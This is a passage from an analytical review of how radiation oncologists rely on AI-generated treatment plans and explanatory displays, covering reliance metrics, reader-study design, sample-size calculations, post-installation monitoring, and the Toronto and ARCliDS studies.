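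Goal counterfactuals avoid most of the uncertainty about causes if they report only dose. When staff relax the heart limit by 2 Gy, rerun the optimiser and see the lung V20 fall, they have made the change and calculated its result from physics. The uncertainty arises when the display converts that dose into a risk.

### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

Because explanations can fail in so many ways, some researchers would rather put the effort into proving that the AI works. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who wrote *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), are among the best-known critics. Ghassemi does think explanations can help people audit and monitor a system to catch its flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*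 opposes making explanations compulsory, because many approved devices use opaque models, and a second model would have to supply the explanations after the fact.

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. Critics of the requirement mainly argue that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands, such as paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe because trials show that they help. If an opaque model is more accurate than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one could lead to avoidable deaths. An explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, so adding explanations creates another way to mislead clinicians.

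Defenders reply that a drug's trial results are a better guide to how it will work in another hospital than an AI model's are. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists in development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, it couldn't grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a reason to examine how developers trained and tested a model, and that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the model will work elsewhere.

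Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them can at most equal the best model overall. This mathematical argument is correct, but it has little bearing on the tools discussed here, because a counterfactual explanation is applied to a finished model and doesn't change its accuracy. Even for models built to be transparent, the argument concerns the best possible model, not the one a developer will find with data from 70 patients. With so few patients, a sensible constraint can improve a model by ruling out nonsensical solutions.

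Critics also point out that people misuse explanations, for instance by preferring those that confirm what they already believe. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), a preprint that Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) later published as a journal comment, accepts this but proposes better interfaces and training as the remedy. It argues that many researchers misread p-values, but that this is not a good reason to give up significance tests. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it assumes that training works, which needs to be tested experimentally.

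For radiotherapy plans, the two sides are partly arguing about different things. However good the planner is, an oncologist can't use an accuracy score to decide whether a particular patient should accept a drier mouth for better tumour coverage. The oncologist needs to see the alternatives, and a recalculated plan shows them whether or not anyone knows how the AI works. The critics' case is much stronger against outcome counterfactuals, because a fluent sentence about risk can hide the fact that the model never learned the effect of dose. Outcome models should therefore be shown to perform well before clinicians rely on their counterfactuals. As *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends, studies of these models should also record how clinicians review and override the recommendations, without waiting until the model's accuracy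 is established.

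## Testing whether a tool improves reliance

A hospital that logs how clinicians review AI plans can count overrides, the plans that clinicians rejected or materially changed. This count falls when the AI produces better plans, but it also falls when clinicians stop catching bad ones. Managers may treat either fall as a success, because each override takes planning time and a good AI planner should need fewer of them.

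### Why fewer overrides is the wrong goal

Suppose a department reviews 100 AI plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a flaw that should prevent approval. The table compares the department's usual review with two hypothetical tools.

| | Sound plans overridden | Flawed plans overridden | All overrides | Flawed plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 12 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 80 |
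| Tool A | 6 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 82 |
| Tool B | 8 | 16 | 24 | 4 | 88 |

Tool A cuts overrides from 24 to 14, but four more flawed plans reach patients. Tool B halves the number of flawed plans that reach patients without changing the total number of overrides, so a log of that total would not show the improvement.

Other common measures also make Tool A look better than it is. It raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 82, because sound plans outnumber flawed ones by four to one. It also raises the share of overrides that were justified, from 50% to 57%. The department can see the harm only if it counts sound and flawed plans separately. Under-reliance falls from 15% of sound plans to 7.5%, while over-reliance rises from 40% of flawed plans to 60%. Tool A prevents six needless overrides but lets through four more flawed plans, so it is worth having only if accepting a flawed plan is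 less than 1.5 times as bad as a needless override. Accepting a flawed plan can leave the patient's tumour uncontrolled, while a needless override adds some hours of work and perhaps a short delay.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Agreement and switching are misleading measures because they don't show whether the advice was right.

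Even a measure of appropriate reliance can mislead if it pools right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against reading its result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

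### Two ratios for measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the pair of ratios that many recent studies use. As in the ARCliDS evaluation, participants make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. The ratios are

relative AI reliance = (initially wrong judgements corrected after right advice) ÷ (all initially wrong judgements followed by right advice),

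relative self-reliance = (initially right judgements kept against wrong advice) ÷ (all initially right judgements followed by wrong advice).

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. A study needs both because a tool can improve one at the expense of the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that showed examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed important features, but lowered relative self-reliance. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the reviews were chosen so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (72% to 69%).

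*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) applied the ratios to the decisions of 223 dermatologists. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating of the lesion on the same scale, and could then revise their own. The researchers made the AI wrong about five lesions and told participants that it was about 80% accurate, but not which ratings were wrong. The 5,352 pairs of answers divide as follows.

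| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |

Relative AI reliance was 139 out of 1,384, or 10.04%, and relative self-reliance was 487 out of 569, or 85.6%. Someone who never changed an answer would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so high self-reliance doesn't necessarily reflect skill at spotting AI errors. These dermatologists mostly kept their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong. The advice produced a net gain of 54 correct answers, about one percentage point.

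The scoring makes the 10% look worse than it is. Küper and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. If a dermatologist moved from 30 to 55 after the AI rated a malignant lesion at 80, they moved halfway towards the correct advice but were scored as ignoring it. Such cases don't change the overall conclusion, because on average participants moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

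The net gain also depends on how many errors the researchers planted. The dermatologists' accuracy rose by about 3 points when the advice was right and fell by about 7 when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an AI that was wrong more than about 31% of the time, its advice would have lowered their overall accuracy. A study of a planning tool should therefore report results separately for sound and flawed plans.

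Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance. A tool that only increases trust would therefore probably help with sound plans and hurt with flawed ones, so measuring trust can't replace measuring either ratio.

A more serious problem for plan review is that the ratios exclude every case in which the first judgement and the AI's advice agree, because nobody can tell whether reliance played a part. Suppose an oncologist is about to approve a flawed plan that the AI recommends, but rejects it after the dashboard shows that another plan would spare the lung without being worse in any other way. The dashboard is meant to prompt this kind of correction, but neither ratio counts it. The dermatologists made such a correction in 3 of 546 cases, which is unsurprising when all they saw was a mark on a scale. The main outcome in a radiotherapy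 study should therefore be the share of flawed plans that clinicians accept, followed by the share of sound plans they override. The two ratios can then help to explain the result.

### When several plans are acceptable

A patient can have several acceptable treatment plans, whereas a skin lesion is either malignant or benign. In the parotid example, an oncologist might reasonably prefer the original plan to one that gives the gland 0.6 Gy less. Scoring that preference as an error would treat it the same as approving a plan that misses part of the tumour.

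Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to right-or-wrong scoring for this reason. They score each decision by its consequences and compare the total with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve from the same information. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

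The 100 invented plans show what the division adds. In this example, a needless override loses 1 point, accepting a flawed plan loses 5, and an ideal reviewer could recognise every flaw from what is on the screen.

| | Total cost | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 52 | 4 | 48 |
| Tool A | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| Tool B | 28 | 4 | 24 |

Clinicians using Tool A override only 14 plans. Even if all 14 were flawed, they would still approve six flawed plans and lose 30 points. They lose the other 36 points by overriding the wrong plans. With no tool, nearly all the loss comes from failing to tell flawed plans from sound ones. Tool A thus helps clinicians somewhat in making this distinction but makes them too ready to approve plans, so its developer might keep the display and make the recommendation less forceful.

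Any such score still requires someone to decide which plans are flawed. Tumours can take years to return, and some side effects take as long to appear. Few studies in any field of medicine wait for such results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 26 studies of treatment decisions and planning, four of which measured effectiveness by patients' clinical outcomes. Researchers who don't use clinical outcomes have to choose a substitute for them.

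| Standard | A plan is flawed if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Specialists who don't know its source would not treat with it | Specialists disagree |
| Planted error | The researchers put a fault into it | The fault may be unlike real ones |
| Protocol limits | It misses a mandatory limit | A poor plan can meet every limit |
| Modelled outcome | Its predicted tumour control or side effects are clearly worse than an alternative's | The prediction may be wrong |

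An expert panel comes closest to ordinary clinical judgement, but one specialist's opinion isn't enough. In Müller and colleagues' slider study, a second prostate doctor leaned towards the navigated plans after the first group had leaned the other way. With five panellists, researchers could call a plan sound if at least four would treat with it and flawed if at least four would not. Disputed plans would stay in the study, because clinicians meet such plans in practice, but would be left out of the main analysis.

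Planting errors lets researchers be more certain about what is wrong with a plan. They could cut the front of the rectum out of its contour, or replace a good plan with one that gives the lung more dose for no benefit. But the choice of errors can decide the result. A counterfactual about planning goals may expose the unnecessary lung dose but is unlikely to reveal the bad contour, so a study that planted only dose errors of this kind would overstate the tool's benefit. Researchers should plant the kinds of faults that the AI planner is known to produce, including those the tool can't show. The share of plans with planted errors matters too, because reviewers who find a fault in every second plan will look harder than they would at work. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines a related problem, in which unbalanced data bias the AI and people misjudge how common each outcome is.

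Software can check whether a plan meets protocol limits, with no disagreement about the result. But if the dashboard marks every missed limit in red, the study will mostly test whether oncologists notice the marks.

Using modelled outcomes to score decisions can be circular. If the same normal tissue complication probability (NTCP) model drives the tool and scores the decisions, a clinician who does whatever the tool suggests will score well even if the model is wrong. The scoring model should at least be derived from different patients than the tool's model.

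The best approach for a reader study is probably to plant errors in some plans and have a panel confirm them. The researchers know what they changed. The panel reviews sound and altered plans without knowing which is which, and removes any error too trivial to matter.

### Designing the reader study

Four arms are enough to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the tool that explains it.

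| Arm | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|
| Plan alone | The dose on the scan, the dose-volume histogram (DVH) and the protocol limits |
| Recommendation | The same, with the AI's recommendation to approve |
| Recommendation and dashboard | The same, with sliders and comparisons with past patients |
| Recommendation and counterfactual | The recommendation screen, with the nearest deliverable alternatives |

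A study with only the first and third arms couldn't separate the effects of the dashboard and the recommendation. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of flawed plans when they see the plan alone, 55% with a recommendation and 42% with a recommendation and dashboard. The dashboard then reverses most of the increase caused by the recommendation, but clinicians still accept slightly more flawed plans than they would with neither.

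The clinicians should be oncologists who approve such plans at work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or other novices as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Simulation is a particular problem for the counterfactual arm because explanations that researchers write by hand will tend to be better than those the software produces.

Each clinician first judges the plan alone, then judges it again with whatever their arm provides. Clinicians in the plan-alone arm should also answer twice, with the same screen and about the same time to reconsider, to measure the effect of a second look. The ARCliDS evaluation couldn't separate this effect from that of the AI. If acceptance of flawed plans falls from 44% to 40% in the plan-alone arm and from 44% to 25% in the dashboard arm, the second look accounts for about 4 points of the dashboard arm's 19-point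 drop.

Asking for a first judgement can change the result. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. A tool tested this way may perform worse in a clinic that skips the step. Half of the clinicians in each arm could therefore go straight to the full screen. Their answers can't be used to calculate the two ratios, but they show what to expect in routine use.

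Many diagnostic studies have the same clinicians work both with and without AI, often with a break of some weeks so that they forget the cases. Strong and colleagues found that 42 of 67 studies comparing clinicians alone with clinicians using AI had multi-reader or within-subject designs. Using the same clinicians in both conditions requires fewer people and cancels out differences in how strict they are. But an oncologist who has learned from a dashboard to ask whether the heart could receive less dose may still ask this without the dashboard, even after the break. Assigning different clinicians to each arm avoids this problem. Every arm should use the same plans, in a random order for each clinician.

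The software should record the time from opening a plan to the final decision, including any wait for a recalculation, and the number of new plans each clinician requests. A short questionnaire can measure mental workload. Slower reviews may be worthwhile if they stop more flawed plans. If Tool B added four minutes to each of the 100 reviews, stopping four more flawed plans would take 400 extra minutes, or 100 minutes per plan. The study should run at the pace of a normal clinic, because Karraz and Shahin cite research in which AI recommendations swayed doctors more when their mental load was higher.

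### How many plans and readers

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in the acceptance of flawed plans from 40% in one arm to 25% in another. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent readings in each arm is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

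where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.325. This gives (1.298 + 0.549)² ÷ 0.0225, or about 152 readings.

Those readings would be independent only if each came from a different plan and a different clinician. With eight clinicians reading each plan, an obvious flaw may catch all eight pairs of eyes and a subtle one may escape them all, so eight readings of one plan contain less information than single readings of eight plans. If the correlation between two readings of the same plan is 0.2, the researchers have to multiply the sample by

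1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4.

They then need 365 readings, or 46 flawed plans per arm, which is more than many centres could collect for a rare tumour.

Clinicians also differ in how strict they are, and this can matter more than the number of plans. Suppose each arm has its own eight oncologists, who each read every plan in that arm, and the correlation between two decisions by the same oncologist is just 0.05. The multiplier gains another term, 0.05 × (plans per reader − 1). With 46 plans, the multiplier becomes 4.65 and the requirement rises to 707 readings. Adding plans hardly helps because the same eight people judge them all, and the arm would need 893 flawed plans to reach the original power. With 20 oncologists, 59 plans would be enough. Küper and colleagues had 223 dermatologists but only 24 cases, so their results may depend on those particular lesions.

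The sound plans need their own sample-size calculation, since a tool could reduce the acceptance of flawed plans by making clinicians reject more plans of every kind. If clinicians override 15% of sound plans, ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points takes roughly 630 independent readings per arm, using a one-sided 5% test and the same 80% chance of success. Testing three comparisons between arms instead of one raises the earlier figure of 152 to about 203, if the researchers split the 5% false-positive risk equally among the comparisons.

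Reviewing this many plans quickly becomes impractical for one oncologist. If one plan in five is flawed, a study with 46 flawed plans needs 230 in total, which would take 27 hours to read at seven minutes each. Making half of the plans flawed cuts this to 11 hours but makes the study less like clinical work. A better solution is to recruit more oncologists and give each a share of the plans, which also reduces the effect of any one person's habits.

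### From silent running to a clinical trial

Before the AI influences any treatment, a hospital can run it silently. The software generates plans and explanations for current patients, but the treating team doesn't see them. Physicists compare the AI plans with the plans patients receive and record how often the software fails on that hospital's scans and equipment. ARCHERY worked in much the same way, since the local teams never saw the automated plans. Silent running supplies real flawed plans for the reader study and an estimate of how common they are, but it can't measure reliance because nobody is relying on the software.

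The next stage is a small study in live care, where the tool affects actual treatment decisions. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to early drug trials, which look at safety and performance before a large trial tests whether the drug works. Their checklist for the stage, DECIDE-AI, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, chosen through a consensus process involving 151 experts from 18 countries.

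DECIDE-AI focuses on whether the tool is useful at small scale, whether it is safe, how people work with it, and what a larger trial would need. For a planning dashboard, this means reporting who used it, what training they had, which software version they used and what went wrong. Version matters because a developer may revise the tool during the study, and results pooled across versions would then not describe the current tool.

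The checklist doesn't prescribe a study design, and a study can satisfy it without testing whether an explanation is good. According to HealthManagement's *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the experts left out interpretability because a tool's clinical value may not depend on it, and user trust because there is no accepted way to measure it. A department testing a counterfactual tool will therefore have to add its own measures of reliance.

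Live studies matter because people behave differently when a patient will receive the plan. Doctors in Toronto chose AI plans less often in live care than in a simulation, according to Clinical Research News' *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (2021). In live studies, researchers can't let a planted error reach a patient, so they have to rely on faults that arise naturally, and a second reviewer must check every plan before treatment. A useful outcome is the number of flawed plans that the oncologist approved but the second reviewer stopped.

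A larger trial would compare review with and without the tool, preferably by randomising oncologists or whole departments. If it randomised patients instead, the same oncologist would do both kinds of review and carry habits from one to the other. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* names two further guidelines for this stage. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's protocol, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results, including the skills users need and an analysis of errors. The trial could report flawed plans, review times and treatment delays within months, while follow-up for recurrence and late side effects continues for years.

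### Monitoring after installation

Once the tool is in routine use, the override log is useful if it records the reason for each override. A short menu could list a wrong contour, poor target coverage, avoidable dose to an organ, patient information missing from the AI's input, and personal preference, with space for a comment. Ten overrides in a month for wrong bladder contours would suggest a fault in the contouring software, while ten for personal preference from one oncologist would be a reason to discuss them with that oncologist.

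Flawed plans that everyone accepted don't show up in the log. If overrides fall from 24% to 14% over a year, the planner may have improved or the reviewers may have grown less careful, as with Tool A. To find out, the department can ask a second specialist to review a random sample of accepted plans without seeing the first decision. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if the specialist finds no flaws in 60 plans, the true rate of flawed plans could still be as high as 5%.

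Karraz and Shahin suggest that clinicians treat the absence of an AI alert as reassurance, and that this becomes more dangerous as they trust the system more. When such a case goes wrong, the record shows the doctor's mistake but no trace of the AI. Their argument is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it applies readily to a dashboard that shows six green lines for a plan with a bad contour. For accepted plans, the log should therefore include the checks that raised no warning.

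Karraz and Shahin also argue that asking for a judgement first can't prevent this, because nothing prompts anyone to ask when the system raises no warning. That may be true of a tool that scans X-rays in the background, but every radiotherapy plan needs a signature, so a department can ask for a first judgement whether or not the software has raised a warning.

The department should decide in advance when to restrict the tool or switch it off. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* recommends explicit operating limits, such as mandatory review by a physician when the target overlaps heavily with an organ at risk. Since an oncologist already reviews every plan, the department might have a second oncologist review those cases, or create a manual plan for comparison. After a software update, the department should repeat both the silent running and the technical checks.

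## How radiation oncologists responded to AI plans and outcome displays

A limited search in early October 2026 found no study that compared how often oncologists overrode AI plans with and without an explanation. Researchers have instead measured how often oncologists choose an AI plan over a human one, how clinicians respond to a recommended dose after seeing its predicted outcomes, and whether physicists notice errors in automated plans.

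### The Toronto prostate study

The best baseline for how oncologists treat unexplained AI plans is a 2021 study led by Chris McIntosh, Leigh Conroy, Ale Berlin and Tom Purdie at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. According to Clinical Research News, the centre was probably the first to use AI to plan curative radiotherapy. According to the hospital network (UHN, 2021), the software searched a library of 99 earlier prostate patients for those most similar to the new patient and derived a plan from theirs. Oncologists then compared this plan with one that a radiation therapist had made in the usual way. They applied the same criteria to both and didn't know which was which.

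Across 100 patients, the oncologists judged 89% of the AI plans clinically acceptable and chose the AI plan over the human one in 72% of comparisons. An AI plan took 47 hours in total to produce, compared with 118 for a human plan. Oncologists chose the AI plan 83% of the time for patients who had already finished treatment, but only 61% of the time for patients who were about to start and would receive the chosen plan.

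Hospital Healthcare reports a p-value of 0.02 for the difference, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The size of the difference is much less certain. If each group had 50 patients, which fits the overall figure of 72%, the true drop could be from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

The oncologists didn't know whether each plan came from AI or a human, so a simple dislike of AI can't explain the drop unless they had learned to recognise the software's style. Hospital Healthcare notes that the researchers could not fully explain it. Purdie suggests that doctors judge differently when they feel that a patient's care is at stake. A doctor responsible for the result may well favour the plan that looks more like those they have approved before, which would usually be the human one. But the two groups also contained different patients, though of similar age and with similar disease, and the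 human planners may have taken more care over plans for patients still awaiting treatment.

Nobody established which plan in each pair was better, so the 61% selection rate cannot show whether under-reliance rose or over-reliance fell. The oncologists may have rejected good AI plans out of caution, which would be a rise in under-reliance, or they may have noticed faults that they overlooked when nothing depended on their choice, which would be a fall in over-reliance.

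The 22-point drop is a problem for anyone who plans to test explanations in a laboratory, because it is larger than the 15-point effect that the reader study sketched in the previous section was designed to detect. Putting every arm of a study in the same setting solves this only if an explanation has the same effect in the laboratory as in the clinic, and it may not. A counterfactual that exposes a needless dose to the lung could look very useful in the laboratory, where clinicians approve most plans with little scrutiny, but add little in the clinic, where they are already looking hard for faults. A display that mainly reassures could have almost no visible effect in a simulation and a large one in the clinic, where doctors hesitate more.

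Other evidence on live use is mixed. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate about how far planning should be automated (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), Harms cites several prospective studies in which doctors' preference for AI plans fell by some percentage points between testing and clinical use. Cardenas replies with a study by Hansen and colleagues of 30 consecutive head and neck patients, in which reviewers who didn't know the source of each plan selected the automated plan for treatment in 29 cases. Those plans lowered the doses to organs at risk by 0.5 to 6.5 Gy while still covering the target. Doctors will evidently choose an automated plan for a real patient if its advantage is large enough.

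Princess Margaret went on to use AI plans for most of its prostate patients. UHN reports that the software took about six months to build and that winning over the staff took more than two years. It credits a gradual introduction, continual consultation with oncologists and regular reports on how well the AI plans performed. None of these is an explanation of an individual plan. (McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories for related technology, so they have a financial interest in its success.)

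### Acceptable plans that doctors don't prefer

The gap between 89% acceptable and 72% preferred is typical, and other studies show how much preference depends on the reviewer. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists compared automated and manual plans for 16 patients and found every automated plan acceptable. One oncologist preferred the automated plan in ten cases and rated one case a tie, while the other preferred it in six. They gave the same answer in 11 cases.

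Oncologists disagreed more in *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation* (2022). The four oncologists considered 90% to 95% of the AI plans acceptable, but two almost never preferred them and the other two often did. If only the first two had taken part, the AI planner would have appeared inferior.

Percentages like these also don't show how weak many preferences are. When doctors compared the plans they had steered with sliders with the dosimetrists' plans, they expressed a preference in 17 cases, and Müller and colleagues recorded 13 of these as slight. For one brain tumour, the doctor would have liked to go back and make a plan between the two. When two plans are nearly equal, a small change in mood or circumstances can reverse the choice, which may partly explain what happened in Toronto.

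Doctors also disagree about what needs fixing. Cardenas cites work by Gronberg and colleagues in which three physicians reviewed plans and flagged organs they thought should receive less dose. For 83% of the flagged organs, only one of the three raised the concern. An override may therefore reflect the reviewer as much as the plan. This disagreement also makes it difficult to choose a default explanation, because a counterfactual about the bladder doesn't help an oncologist who is worried about the bowel.

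Cardenas and colleagues also disagree about what an override means. In a prospective study by Bakx and colleagues, 37 of 50 AI breast plans met every clinical goal without changes, yet dosimetrists adjusted about a third of those 37 anyway. Harms sees these adjustments as judgement that dose limits cannot capture, while Cardenas sees them as unnecessary rework that makes plans less consistent. To settle this, specialists would have to compare the plans from before and after adjustment without knowing which was which.

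### The ARCliDS reader study

The Toronto oncologists saw two finished plans and nothing else. The clinicians in Niraula and colleagues' 2025 study used the ARCliDS display described earlier, which marks the recommended dose on a plot of predicted outcomes. This is the closest any radiotherapy study has come to testing an explanatory display.

Thirteen clinicians from two American cancer centres took part. Nine each evaluated eight lung cancer patients and eight each evaluated nine liver cancer patients, giving 72 evaluations for each disease. Four clinicians evaluated both groups. Everyone first watched a ten-minute tutorial and a demonstration. For each patient, they entered a dose for the remaining sessions before seeing the AI page and again afterwards. The usual dose is 2 Gy per session for lung cancer and 10 Gy for liver cancer.

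Most of the participants didn't specialise in the disease they were judging. According to the preprint by Niraula and colleagues, five of the nine lung evaluators were residents (doctors still training as specialists), and only one specialised in lung cancer. Three of the eight liver evaluators specialised in liver or digestive cancers. Changing the dose partway through treatment is also not yet standard practice, so the clinicians were using AI for an unfamiliar decision and might behave differently when approving a routine plan.

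| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after seeing the AI page | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Correlation between the change and the initial gap from the AI's dose | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between trust and final agreement with the AI | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Agreement between clinicians before AI (95% interval) | 0.102 (−0.003 to 0.426) | 0.117 (0.004 to 0.427) |
| Agreement between clinicians after AI (95% interval) | 0.201 (0.039 to 0.584) | 0.195 (0.045 to 0.537) |

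Clinicians varied widely in the share of decisions they changed, from none to all eight in the lung group and from 22% to 67% in the liver group. Some changes raised the dose and others lowered it, so the average dose didn't shift significantly for most clinicians and most patients.

Two evaluators changed none of the lung doses, apparently for different reasons. One, a resident, pointed out that major trials had found no benefit from higher doses and wrote that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The same resident did change liver doses, in one case from 7 to 4 Gy when the AI recommended 4.2, so the objection was to raising lung doses rather than to the software in general. The other, a prostate specialist with 21 years' experience, gave the AI the maximum trust score for all eight patients but kept every original dose, so trust scores alone would have overstated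 this person's use of the AI.

### What the correlations show

Niraula and colleagues found that the further a clinician's first answer was from the AI's dose, the more the clinician tended to move towards that dose. They read this as evidence of the AI's influence. Some of the correlation would appear without any influence, because the distance and the movement are both calculated by subtracting the first answer. A clinician whose first answer happens to be unusually high will probably give a lower one the second time, and the AI's dose will also tend to be lower than that first answer.

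A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the AI recommended the same dose for everyone, nobody paid any attention to it, and the first and second answers were equally spread out. The expected correlation would then be

√((1 − r) ÷ 2),

where r is the correlation between the first and second answers. The preprint reports rank correlations of 0.61 for lung and 0.77 for liver, which give expected values of about 0.44 and 0.34. The AI's doses did in fact vary between patients, and that would lower both figures. The observed correlations of 0.53 and 0.60 therefore still suggest that the AI had some influence, especially on the liver decisions, but less than they appear to. A group that answered twice without seeing the AI would have measured the effect directly.

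The correlation between trust and agreement also results partly from how trust was scored. Clinicians' trust scores, which ran from 0 to 5, were based on their answers to four questions, and two of the five points came from agreeing with the AI's recommended dose range. People who say they agree with a dose will tend to choose something close to it, so the correlation doesn't show that trust caused their choice.

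Clinicians' confidence may also have reflected familiarity, so a tool might make them more confident only because its plans match their usual practice. In the liver group, clinicians were more confident in doses closer to the usual 10 Gy, and this correlation was stronger after they had seen the AI page (0.48) than before (0.32). For lung cancer, the correlation was close to zero.

Agreement between clinicians roughly doubled, but from a very low level. The table measures agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in doses that comes from differences between patients. A value of 0.2 means that about four fifths of the variation still came from differences between clinicians and from inconsistency. The intervals before and after overlap almost entirely, so the data are compatible with no improvement. Even a real improvement in agreement would not show that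 the decisions were better, just as agreement between two oncologists who correct the same AI contour does not show that the contour is better.

### How clinicians used the outcome curves

Clinicians could comment on each decision, and their 48 written remarks are more revealing than the correlations. In several, clinicians describe rejecting the AI's recommended dose because of what they saw on its outcome plot. All doses below are in Gy per session.

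| Patient | First dose | AI's dose | Final dose | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 4 | Predicted control kept gaining on predicted complications as the dose rose |
| Lung 8 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | Going up to 3 Gy would add 2 points of control and 3 of complications |
| Liver 4 | 10 | 9.6 | 3 | Complications rose sharply for a small change in control |
| Liver 5 | 10 | 9.1 | 11 | More dose seemed to bring an advantage |
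| Liver 7 | 8 | 7.8 | 5 | Control rose little while complications rose more |

Niraula and colleagues classify the decisions for lung patient 8 and liver patients 5 and 7 as bypassing the recommendation, and the other two decisions fit the same description. Only two people made these five decisions. A resident made both lung decisions, and a liver specialist with 14 years' experience made all three liver decisions.

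For lung patient 8, the display worked as its designers would have hoped. The resident compared the options, decided that the last 0.8 Gy of the recommended 3 Gy wasn't worth its risk, and chose 2.2 Gy. That dose also does better on the software's own score, TCP × (1 − NTCP), at about 0.254 compared with 0.245 for 3 Gy. Without the plot, the resident could not have known that another dose scored higher than the recommended one.

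The same resident's decision for lung patient 4 is more worrying. The resident noticed that the gap between the two probabilities kept widening with dose, asked why the AI hadn't gone higher, and moved from 2 Gy to 4 Gy, the maximum the software allowed. Over ten sessions that adds 20 Gy. The resident's confidence fell from 3 to 2 out of 5, so the plot led to a drastic dose change without convincing the resident.

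Liver patient 4 shows the opposite risk. The specialist first chose 10 Gy, close to the AI's 9.6, with complete confidence. After seeing the plot, the specialist cut the dose to 3 Gy, with a confidence of 2. The liver model's control curve is nearly flat, so a large dose cut appears to barely reduce control. Nobody knows which dose would have been best for this patient. But if the curve is flat only because the training data contained so few failures, the display led the specialist to abandon a sound decision that the AI's recommendation would have supported.

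Niraula and colleagues think it is good that clinicians watched the complication estimates and sometimes bypassed the AI's recommendation in order to lower the risk, since following it blindly could lead to errors. This is reasonable, but the same software produced both the estimates and the recommendation, so a clinician who rejected the AI's dose because of those estimates was still relying on the AI. Counting such decisions as overrides would make these clinicians look more independent of the AI than they were.

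Other remarks exposed a gap in the display, where the lung model's complication probability covers only lung inflammation. The lung specialist was mainly concerned about the oesophagus, which lay close to several of the tumours. The specialist thought the predicted risk for one patient was too low and kept the dose at 2 Gy. A resident asked which organs the figure included. Anyone who assumed it included all of them could have concluded from a flat curve that it was safe to raise the dose. Labelling the axis "risk of lung inflammation" would have been easy and would have prevented this misunderstanding.

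One case suggests that clinicians can act on a display they don't believe. The liver specialist marked the outcome estimates for liver patient 2 as unrealistic, noting that they seemed to show better control and less toxicity at higher doses. The specialist still raised the dose from 8 to 9 Gy, close to the AI's 9.5 Gy.

### Whether the AI improved the decisions

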